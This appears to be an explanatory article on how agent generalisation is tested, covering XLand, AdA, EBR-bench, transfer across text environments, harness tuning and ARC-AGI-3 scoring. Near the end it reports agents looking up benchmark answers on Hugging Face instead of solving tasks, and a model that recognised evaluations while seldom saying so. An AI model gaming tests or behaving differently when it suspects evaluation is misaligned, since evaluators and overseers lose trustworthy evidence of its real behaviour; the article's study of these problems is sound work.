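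They ran a version of this game with photographs of clothing. The agent had to name the item and lost a point for every wrong answer until it got the right one. An agent trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, kept repeating its first guess when it was wrong. Two variants matched its training performance but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

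After training, many versions of a game fit everything the agent has seen. In one version an unfamiliar picture means the left door, in another the right. Entering a new level is like playing a game in which someone has secretly picked one of these versions. Ghosh and colleagues call this game the *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a game with hidden state, and "epistemic" means that the agent's own ignorance is what hides it. Let $D$ be the training experience, $P(M \mid D)$ the probability that version $M$ is the true one given that experience, and $J_M(\pi)$ the average score of policy $\pi$ in version $M$. The expected test score is then

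$$J(\pi) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\, J_M(\pi).$$

The policy that maximises this sum generally depends on the history, because opening a wrong door gives the agent evidence about which version it is in. The best policy may even choose an action that is second best in every version. In one of their examples, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a map, which works every time in the training zoos, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. If the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it should peek, even though the map works better in training.

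The equation holds if the true game comes from the distribution behind $P$, but nobody can compute $P$ for a realistic game. Ghosh and colleagues approximated it by training four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalising each for departing from a combined policy. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels, the combined policy beat PPO on new levels in three and matched it in the fourth.

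When an agent gets a single attempt, exploring is worthwhile only if the agent can use what it learns before the attempt ends. If the test scores only a later attempt, the agent can spend the whole first attempt exploring.

### XLand: new goals in a familiar world

DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D world, varies the goal of a game as well as its layout. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes three parts to each task: a landscape, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. The landscape has floors and ramps, with coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A generator assembles each goal from conditions such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is to stay out of sight. Each task lasts 900 steps, or about two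 minutes, and a player earns a point for every step on which its goal is met.

The agent receives its goal as an input, so unlike the CoinRun agent, it doesn't have to infer what the designer wants. But it doesn't see its score, so it has to recognise success from what it observes. The controls and physics stay the same throughout.

Stooke and colleagues used validation tasks to guide training. To keep these from being near-copies of test tasks, they defined a distance between games and between worlds, and excluded any that were too close to those in the test set. They also checked that no training task matched a task in the validation or test set. The test set combined 1,678 world-game pairs with seven kinds of co-player, giving 11,746 tasks. They added 42 hand-designed tasks, some of which the generator could not have produced.

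Like Procgen's designers, the researchers rescaled the scores to make games comparable. They divided each score by a reference score, which was the score achieved by the best mixture of a set of trained agents. They sorted the games from worst to best and reported percentiles up to the median. If an agent's 10th percentile is 82%, it reaches at least 82% of the reference score in nine games out of ten. With an average, excellent play in some games could hide complete failure in others.

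The XLand researchers trained five generations of agents, with each new generation learning at first from the best agent of the previous one. From the second generation to the fifth, the 10th percentile score rose from 23% to 82% and the median from 79% to 112%. The median can exceed 100% because scores are measured against what other agents achieved, not the best possible play. Part of the rise came from a change of objective, since the first two generations had trained mainly to explore. The final agent scored at least some points in 95% of the test tasks, and the researchers judged the rest impossible even for a person.

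These were the agent's first attempts, but it could still experiment during each one. In one hand-designed task, the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have had a habit of moving objects around when stuck, rather than a plan to build a ramp.

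### AdA: the same task several times

Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, made discovery and practice part of the test. It added rules that differ from task to task. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. The game can hide such a rule from the player, who then has to find it by experiment. Bringing the wrong objects together may destroy something the goal requires.

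The team's agent, AdA, played each task for a fixed number of trials lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory. Its network weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could improve only from what it remembered. The score was the reward in the last trial alone. The team normalised this score by dividing it by the reward of a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks, a rough substitute for unlimited practice.

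On 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator, extra trials raised the score in over 80% of cases. The second trial helped most, but scores kept rising up to the thirteenth, although AdA had never had more than six in training. In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried combinations of objects when it had only one or two trials. With more, it went straight to the right objects, and by the eighth trial it scored nearly as much as the copy that had trained on the task. Training for repeated trials did not lower AdA's score on the first trial, where it matched an agent that had trained only for single trials.

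A longer memory and a larger network each improved the score after many trials more than the score on the first trial. A zero-shot test would therefore have understated the value of both.

The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice at a similar pace. Their absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag. People could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA could not, and the team notes that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. AdA had trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks full of objects that combine and vanish, so it had already learned how to experiment in this kind of world. Its results show that it can quickly learn new rules in worlds like those it trained on.

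### Earthborne Rangers

Language models have already learned something about most popular games. To test whether they can learn an unfamiliar one, the research group Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced the benchmark, EBR-bench, in July. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model can achieve up to 21 objectives. It gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, and can keep notes.

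In the longer of two original settings, a model played Earthborne Rangers 30 times and was told that only the last six playthroughs counted, so it could use the first 24 to learn. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still stayed roughly flat throughout, far below the 20 objectives of one expert human player. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year before, but only because they started from higher scores.

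Their main tactical weakness was taking too much *fatigue*, the game's form of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, and random play takes 3.5. Epoch translates these figures into about 15, 7.7 and 5.3 rounds per day. That fits a 24-card deck that loses one card per round plus the fatigue, since 24 / (1 + 0.6) = 15. The models thus had about half as many rounds as the expert to pursue objectives, and this didn't improve with practice.

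The models also made little use of the free playthroughs to compare strategies. Players build their deck before they start, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The main choices alone (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) give 32 types of deck. Every model used a single type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and some never tried a second. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1.

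Poor exploration wasn't the whole problem. When Epoch gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A model that can't carry out good advice wouldn't have gained much from better notes of its own either. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so the small gain may have been partly due to the first guide.

### Scores since July

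Epoch has since changed the rules so that a standard run has ten playthroughs, eight for learning and two for scoring, and the better of the two counts. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* also describes a study in which 13 people with varying experience completed the test through a similar text interface. Epoch paid them a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than AI", and a larger one for reaching 15. The best human score so far is 21.

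That label soon went out of date, because GPT-6 Astra achieved all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts, as Ou and Yen (2026) report in *EBR-bench update*. It exploited one card that lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel. Epoch considers this legitimate play, and the best human participant had used the same card, but Epoch banned it so that a model would have to do well at more of the game than finding one trick. The drawback is that free playthroughs are meant for discovering unusually powerful cards like this one. Epoch reports that since the release of Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best.

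A high score after practice doesn't prove that practice helped, because a model may have been good from the start. Epoch also runs each model with only two playthroughs, both scored, and subtracts that result from the result with ten. This difference, the *learning score*, was zero or negative for the models tested in July. By October it was 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and between 2 and 3 for other frontier models. More recently, Ou named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's learning score looks substantial too, so which models were first presumably depends on the setting.

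The human comparison is also rough. People can't forget the game and start again with only two playthroughs, so Epoch subtracts their first two scores from their last two. The players knew that the early playthroughs didn't count and may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate their learning, though Epoch saw no sign of this in the records of play. Learning scores also have a ceiling, since a model that achieves 18 objectives without practice can gain at most 3.

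### What each scoring rule makes worthwhile

Practice can erase a ranking as well as reverse it. On a first attempt at the two-door game, a mouse whose prior assumptions lead it to guess right 70% of the time beats one that guesses right 50% of the time. If the mice may visit the same level twice and only the second visit counts, both can find the right door on the first visit and score equally on the second.

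Practice also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a player has a familiar deck that always achieves 8 objectives, and each unfamiliar deck has a 10% chance of being one that achieves 14 and otherwise achieves 4. On a single scored playthrough, an unfamiliar deck would average 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 objectives, so the player should use the familiar one. With eight unscored practice playthroughs first, the player can try eight new decks and return to the familiar one if none is good. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the expected score rises to 0.57 × 14 + 0.43 × 8, or about 11.4. A model that spends all eight practice playthroughs on its usual deck misses this gain, but the same habit would not lower its score on a zero-shot test.

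How the final scores are combined also affects which strategy does best. The original EBR-bench averaged them, but the current version takes the better of two. Suppose one strategy always achieves 12 objectives and another achieves 18 or 4 with equal probability. The steady strategy has the higher average, 12 to 11. When only the better of two playthroughs counts, the riskier strategy does better, because it scores 18 three times out of four and averages 14.5.

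Tests differ in how they treat practice. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action against the agent, while AutumnBench has a separate exploration phase without any reward. Agents may also differ in how well they choose their practice. In McPheeters (2026), *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, language models get one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. This is only a correlation, and better models may finish a working program sooner and have more time left to practise.

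### Learning or note-keeping?

A language model's weights don't change between playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. It can carry over what it learns only in its notes or in the summaries that replace the record of play when that record gets too long (*compaction*). A test that allows practice may therefore reward good note-keeping software as much as a model that learns well.

Epoch's own data support this objection. Its harness used to start compaction when the record filled about 90% of the space a model can read. Starting it at 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Each change equals more than two objectives, about as much as most frontier models had gained from practice by October. The harness can matter even more on other tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*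 reports a score of 62.7% or 99.9% for the same model, depending on how the harness keeps its memory.

Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch hired, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It recommended making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and using one compaction method for every model. Epoch declined all three, replying that deciding what to write down and coping with the loss of everything else are part of learning on the job. It found the case for a single compaction method compelling, but kept each company's own method because that is what users would have. Epoch also accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models could learn.

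The reply is convincing about the notes, because every model starts with the same empty folder and writes its own notes, and a model that keeps useless notes has learned less. The reply is weaker about compaction, because the models use different software for it. The learning score doesn't remove this difference, since good summaries help more over ten playthroughs than over two. A ranking of models from different companies therefore partly reflects differences in the companies' software.

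*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on sequences of tasks with and without memory. Models that simply kept their earlier work in context gained more than those using dedicated memory products.

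## New tasks or new environments: language-model agents

In the Earthborne Rangers tests, the models' weights stayed fixed. Developers can also change the weights by having a language model attempt tasks in websites, text games and software projects, then training it on the results. Such a model brings general knowledge to an unfamiliar environment, but it can still learn behaviour that works only in the environments where it trained.

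### How the training works

An agent might be asked to buy a blue cotton shirt for under $30 on a simulated shopping site. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and one action, such as a search query or a click, and the harness returns the text of the next page. When the attempt ends, a program called the *grader* assigns a reward, usually between 0 and 1. A shopping grader compares the purchase with the request. A software grader typically runs tests on the code the agent changed.

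The model attempts each task several times. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the training program compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with $m$, the average reward of all the attempts at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The program then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a positive $A_i$, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them.

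Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, had this problem with a collection of simulated office tasks. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights earned a reward on only 16.8% of the training tasks when given four attempts at each. When the graders gave partial credit for each requirement met, the figure rose to 82.7%.

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including habits that depend on one environment's tools, layout or grader. An agent might learn that the best match is always at the top of the search results, or that the grader only reads the last line of a file. Held-out tasks in the same environment have the same search page and grader, so these habits still raise the score and the test can't detect them. Held-out CoinRun levels had the same weakness, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

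For this reason, Surge also tested its model on three public benchmarks kept out of training. The model gained 17.3 points on held-out tasks from Surge's own collection, but only 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on the public benchmarks. The 9.6-point gain was on Toolathlon, which Surge's collection is named after and presumably resembles. Specialisation may not explain the whole difference, since some benchmarks are harder to improve on.

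### Training in one environment and testing in four others

Xi and colleagues measured transfer more systematically, using five text-only environments. In WebShop, the agent shops online, and in SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in BabyAI, it finds and moves objects in a grid of rooms. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights (3B and 7B), using GRPO with eight attempts per task.

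They first held out tasks of a different difficulty, sorting each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training the 7B model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the agent generalises very well.

Next they trained a model in one environment and tested it in all five. The *held-in* gain is its improvement over the untrained model in the environment it trained in, and the *held-out* gain is its average improvement in the other four. In the table for the 7B model, the top row gives the untrained model's scores, averaged over eight attempts per task. The other rows give the change in points after training, with the held-in gains in bold.

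| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
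| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environments it was trained on and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained about 51 and 3.3 points. Each environment had only 90 to 400 test tasks, so a change of two or three points in a single cell may be noise, but the difference between held-in and held-out gains is far too large to be noise.

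Training on WebShop, SearchQA or ALFWorld raised both models' average scores on the other environments. Training on TextCraft gave the 7B model its largest held-out gain but lowered the 3B model's held-out score by 0.66 points. The clearest case of transfer was between two environments that involve searching: training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.48 points. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item from the results.

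Some environments were also easier to transfer *to* than others. Most of the trained agents improved on TextCraft and BabyAI, which need little background knowledge, but few improved much on ALFWorld or SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the latter two environments' strict rules about which actions are valid and their lack of helpful feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. These features can't fully explain the difference, because TextCraft matches ALFWorld on every feature in the paper's comparison, including strict rules and sparse rewards.

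### What BabyAI training damaged

Training on BabyAI raised the 7B model's score there from 67.00 to 88.79, so a test on new BabyAI tasks alone would have shown only improvement. But the model's average score across the four other environments fell by 3.23 points. Its WebShop score dropped from 28.59 to 10.25 and its SearchQA score also fell, while its scores on the other two rose slightly.

Xi and colleagues think the cause is that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. In their view, the model came to rely on this list, became worse at planning over many steps, and then failed to produce valid actions where there was no list. This is plausible, but two of their results don't fit it well. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list the actions either, yet the same model gained 5.6 and 1.6 points there. The 3B model's WebShop score also rose after BabyAI training, from 15.30 to 28.36. Training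 a model on BabyAI without the list would test this explanation more directly.

Training on BabyAI also did damage when it came second, after another environment. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.30 on WebShop, but only 23.00 after further training on BabyAI. The order of training also affected scores on TextCraft, where a model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher than one trained in the reverse order, perhaps because BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it an easier place to start.

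Developers can avoid much of this by training on more environments. Agents rarely lost much of what they had learned in the first environment when they trained in a second, and training on all five in turn worked about as well as training on a mix of them. But once all five are in the training set, we can no longer use scores on them to judge how the agent would do in a sixth.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini sort the failures by type. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten steps accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. Agents in every environment often became confident of an answer and stopped checking it.

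These were small models from one family, trained with one algorithm, so larger ones may transfer better. Other studies also point to partial transfer. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, built a sandbox where they could change the users' requests, the tools, the tools' responses or the subject area. Agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reinforcement learning both got worse when these changed, to varying degrees. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports some improvement in unseen domains after training an 8-billion-parameter model on sequences of related tasks.

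Skill at predicting an environment may carry over better than skill at acting in it. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands, and its score on this task rose by 14.2 points. Its scores for predicting the responses of search engines, software projects and other tools, none of which were in that stage of training, rose by 11.8, 11.5 and 5.0 points. The comparison with Xi and colleagues' results is loose because the two studies used different models and scales. The difference may arise because a predictor can benefit from general knowledge of how errors and changes work on computers, while an agent also has to issue commands in exactly the form that the new environment accepts.

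### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

That obstacle disappears if every environment accepts the same actions. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse, so its controls stay much the same from game to game. The team trained a small Gemini model on recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success could be checked automatically (*SIMA 2*, 2025). The training covered seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, and three research environments.

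The team kept several games out of this training and measured success rates in two of them: *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, where the agent faced 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than ten percentage points in both. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed two of the 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 2 completed 26. That doesn't mean SIMA 2 had a 52% success rate, because it tried each kind from 15 starting situations, and a kind could count as completed even if the agent failed in most of them.

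For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 32% of a sample of 25 *ASKA* tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human newcomer, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly. People also learned a game's basics within two or three tasks, so they would probably have scored much higher on a test that allowed practice.

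SIMA 2 had not trained on Minecraft, but Gemini had learned a lot about the game from the internet. The team chose it partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. *ASKA* is a cleaner test because it came out in June 2024, although, like several of the training games, it involves gathering wood, crafting tools and using menus. Without the game training, however, the small Gemini model succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks across the ten training environments, and a larger Gemini model in 7.0%. SIMA 2's results in the held-out games therefore probably depend on both general knowledge and practice with the controls.

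### Professional software

DeepMind knew which games it had left out of training, but outsiders who test a commercial model usually don't know what it was trained on. They have to look for environments that developers are unlikely to have used. GauntletBench, a benchmark from June 2026, has 20 tasks in each of five web applications for professional work: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people with no expertise in the field completed over 80%.

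The tasks are both unfamiliar and visually demanding. They require the agent to follow changes over time, read diagrams and reason about 3D shapes. An agent with poor visual perception would fail even in an application it knew well. The 19.1% is therefore weak evidence of how much unfamiliarity alone hurts performance. To separate the two causes, testers could set similar visual tasks in a familiar application.

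Agents do much better on ordinary desktop software. In Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, the best models score 85% to 86% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in common desktop and web applications. On professional software for design, video, audio and 3D work, GPT-5.4 scores 31.6% in DeskCraft's *Desktop GUI Agent Benchmark* (2026), a score closer to the GauntletBench result.

Nobody seems to have published a later GauntletBench score, and the June figure predates GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. Scores on difficult work can rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index, for example, measures how often an AI's finished freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result rose from 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The gap between agents and people on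 GauntletBench may therefore be much smaller now than in June.

### Tuning the harness

An agent can also overfit without any change to its model. A harness can strongly affect a score, as on ARC-AGI-3, so developers have good reason to tune it. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, describe a system at Salesforce that does this automatically while the model stays fixed. The system proposes a change to the harness's instructions, tools or control flow and runs the changed agent on training tasks. If $\Delta_t$ is the resulting change in the success rate on task $t$, the system considers keeping the new version only when

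$$\sum_t \Delta_t > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \max(-\Delta_t, 0) \le \delta.$$

The first condition requires a net gain, and the second limits the total loss on tasks that got worse to a small amount $\delta$. The system retests promising versions because a lucky run can look like progress. It also sometimes merges versions that solve different tasks.

In one experiment, the system tuned a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 94 command-line tasks from the TerminalWorld benchmark. The researchers then froze the harness and tested it on 41 other tasks. The training score rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the number of test tasks solved rose only from 25 to 28. If the tuning had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 45% of the time.

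Before the tuning, the agent scored higher on the test tasks (61%) than on the training tasks. Afterwards it scored almost 32 points lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks. The training figures are rough, because the system kept changing which of the 94 tasks it used, but they show how misleading a training score can be even when the model's weights haven't changed. Four other versions with high training scores solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the test tasks, and the one that solved 24 did slightly worse than the original harness.

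The system had a much larger effect on web tasks. After it tuned a harness for GPT-5.5 on 300 artificial tasks, the score on 1,260 separate tasks rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, with successes by forbidden shortcuts counted as failures. Luck can't explain that gain, but it is less impressive because the original harness was designed for coding, and GPT-5.5 already scored 86.1% with a standard browser harness. The artificial tasks also came from descriptions of the same ten web applications used in the test, so the test covered new tasks in familiar environments.

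A third experiment did test on a different benchmark. A harness tuned on terminal tasks solved 84.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, while a reference harness solved 80.8%. The reference was a different harness rather than the untuned version of the same one, so we can't tell how much of the 3.4-point difference came from the tuning.

There is still little evidence that the system improves performance in new environments, although Zhang, Dai and colleagues conclude that it produces "general agent competence". The system's changes look general, since the seven skills it added for terminal tasks all concern working out what a task requires and checking the result.

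### Matching the hold-out to the claim

Developers should choose what to hold out based on what they want to claim about an agent. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) proposed that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more a benchmark's test material should differ from the training material. The paper distinguishes four levels of generality and counts how many of 17 agent benchmarks had a suitable hold-out.

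| What the agent is meant to do | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| One task, under fixed conditions | New examples from the same source | 1 of 1 |
| One task, under changing conditions | Examples from a different source | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable hold-out, counting those whose designers had only said they intended to add one. Seven had no hold-out and no stated plan for one. The researchers often had to guess which level a benchmark was meant for, because its designers had not said.

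Their main example is STeP, which then led the rankings on WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP solved 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next agent. Its developers had written rules for particular tasks in advance. For instance, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This works until the site changes its addresses. Even if each rule has only a 2% chance of failing, a task that uses 30 of them fails 45% of the time. The design made sense for STeP's developers, who had set out to solve known tasks, but the rankings could easily have misled a company choosing a web agent.

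The paper makes benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing a test without shortcuts is easier than inspecting every agent for them. It also recommends keeping the test set secret. Secrecy helps less if developers repeatedly test against the same hidden set, as the ARC Prize contests illustrate.

By this principle, the 7B model's score of 86.50 on WebShop after training there is good evidence that it can handle more WebShop tasks, but poor evidence that it can handle shopping sites in general. Xi and colleagues' results show that the score also implies little about how well the model does household chores.

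### Practice in 2026

Some researchers now hold out much more than they did in 2024. *The Trinity* (2026) describes a system that improves its harness on 28 benchmarks and is then tested on 18 others, but the two sets cover the same kinds of task. For example, the training set includes Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden code, and the test set includes a similar game of deducing a hidden object. This split suits claims about new benchmarks within familiar domains, but claims about new domains would need a different one.

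Testing within one environment is still common. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that most open work on reinforcement learning for long-horizon agents trains in one domain and reports gains in the same domain. One example is *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which modifies existing environments to target an agent's weaknesses. The researchers report gains of up to 9.0 points on held-out tasks from five benchmarks. They used separate tasks for training and testing but drew both from the same benchmark, so the agent had already practised in the test environment.

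A well-designed split between training and test data can also fail when the test is run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used language models to search the records for odd behaviour. The researchers found two problems that final scores would not have revealed. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, to find the answers instead of solving the task. One harness contained leaked test data, and the researchers discarded its results.

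### Agents that recognise a test

Even a completely new environment may look like a test, and recent models often notice. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its behaviour in held-out environments is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, and its transcripts will often not show that it was suspicious.

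## Private games scored by number of moves: ARC-AGI-3

When testers can't find out what a commercial model was trained on, they can build new environments and keep them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, did this for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 short computer games that it launched in March 2026. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game.

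The earlier benchmarks ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, all shown at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to act to get any evidence, and every action counts against the player's score. The design follows Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills.

### Games without instructions

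The foundation describes the format in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A game appears on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player acts by pressing one of up to five keys, undoing a move or clicking on a cell, and each game offers its own selection of these actions. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

The designers assumed only what psychologists call *core knowledge*: that objects persist and collide, that one shape can enclose another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go", so training on text gives a language model little direct help. Each game has at least six levels. Level 1 is easy, and in the game ls20, random play wins it once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, and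 random play should win each of them no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it has to send through the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for its annual contest. It deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, with few shared mechanics, so a developer who generates thousands of games like the public ones may not cover the private ones.

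The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. As a practical check, they asked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if the separate programs take 400 and 600 lines, and a single program of 500 lines or fewer solves both games, the games are probably too similar. As with description length, the joint program has to state only once what the two games have in common.

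This check is quite lenient. A program that plays both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either game alone. If the separate programs were already as short as possible, the joint program could be half their combined length only if all three were the same length, which would mean that a shortest program for one game also played the other. Two games that shared a third of their solution would pass easily. People usually write programs that are longer than necessary, so in practice the check can catch somewhat looser similarities.

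### Calibrating the games on people

ARC Prize had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

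ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game has passed this filter, but a typical person does not solve them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scores 48% on the public games under the formula that ARC Prize applies to models.

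At the launch, ARC Prize contrasted a human figure of 100% with AI scores below 1%. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is an average score for efficiency. The fairer comparison was between something like 48% and less than 1%, which was still a very large gap. The forum commenter momom2 calls ARC Prize's comparison "basically p-hacking", because ARC Prize picked games that people could solve and took its baseline from those who succeeded. That accusation is too strong, because ARC Prize describes the selection openly and games that nobody can solve would be of little use in comparing AI with people.

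### Counting moves

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the middle person as the baseline. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two. Let $h_l$ be this baseline for level $l$, and $a_l$ the number of moves the agent used. The level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

or zero if the agent didn't complete the level. Later levels count for more, because level $l$ has weight $l$. If the agent completes the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, its score for the game is

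$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by completing the others in very few moves. The benchmark score is the average of $E$ over all games.

For example, a game might have five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 moves. An agent completes the first four levels in 10, 20, 20 and 40 moves and fails the fifth.

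| Level (= weight) | Agent's moves | Human moves ÷ agent's moves | Squared | Weight × squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

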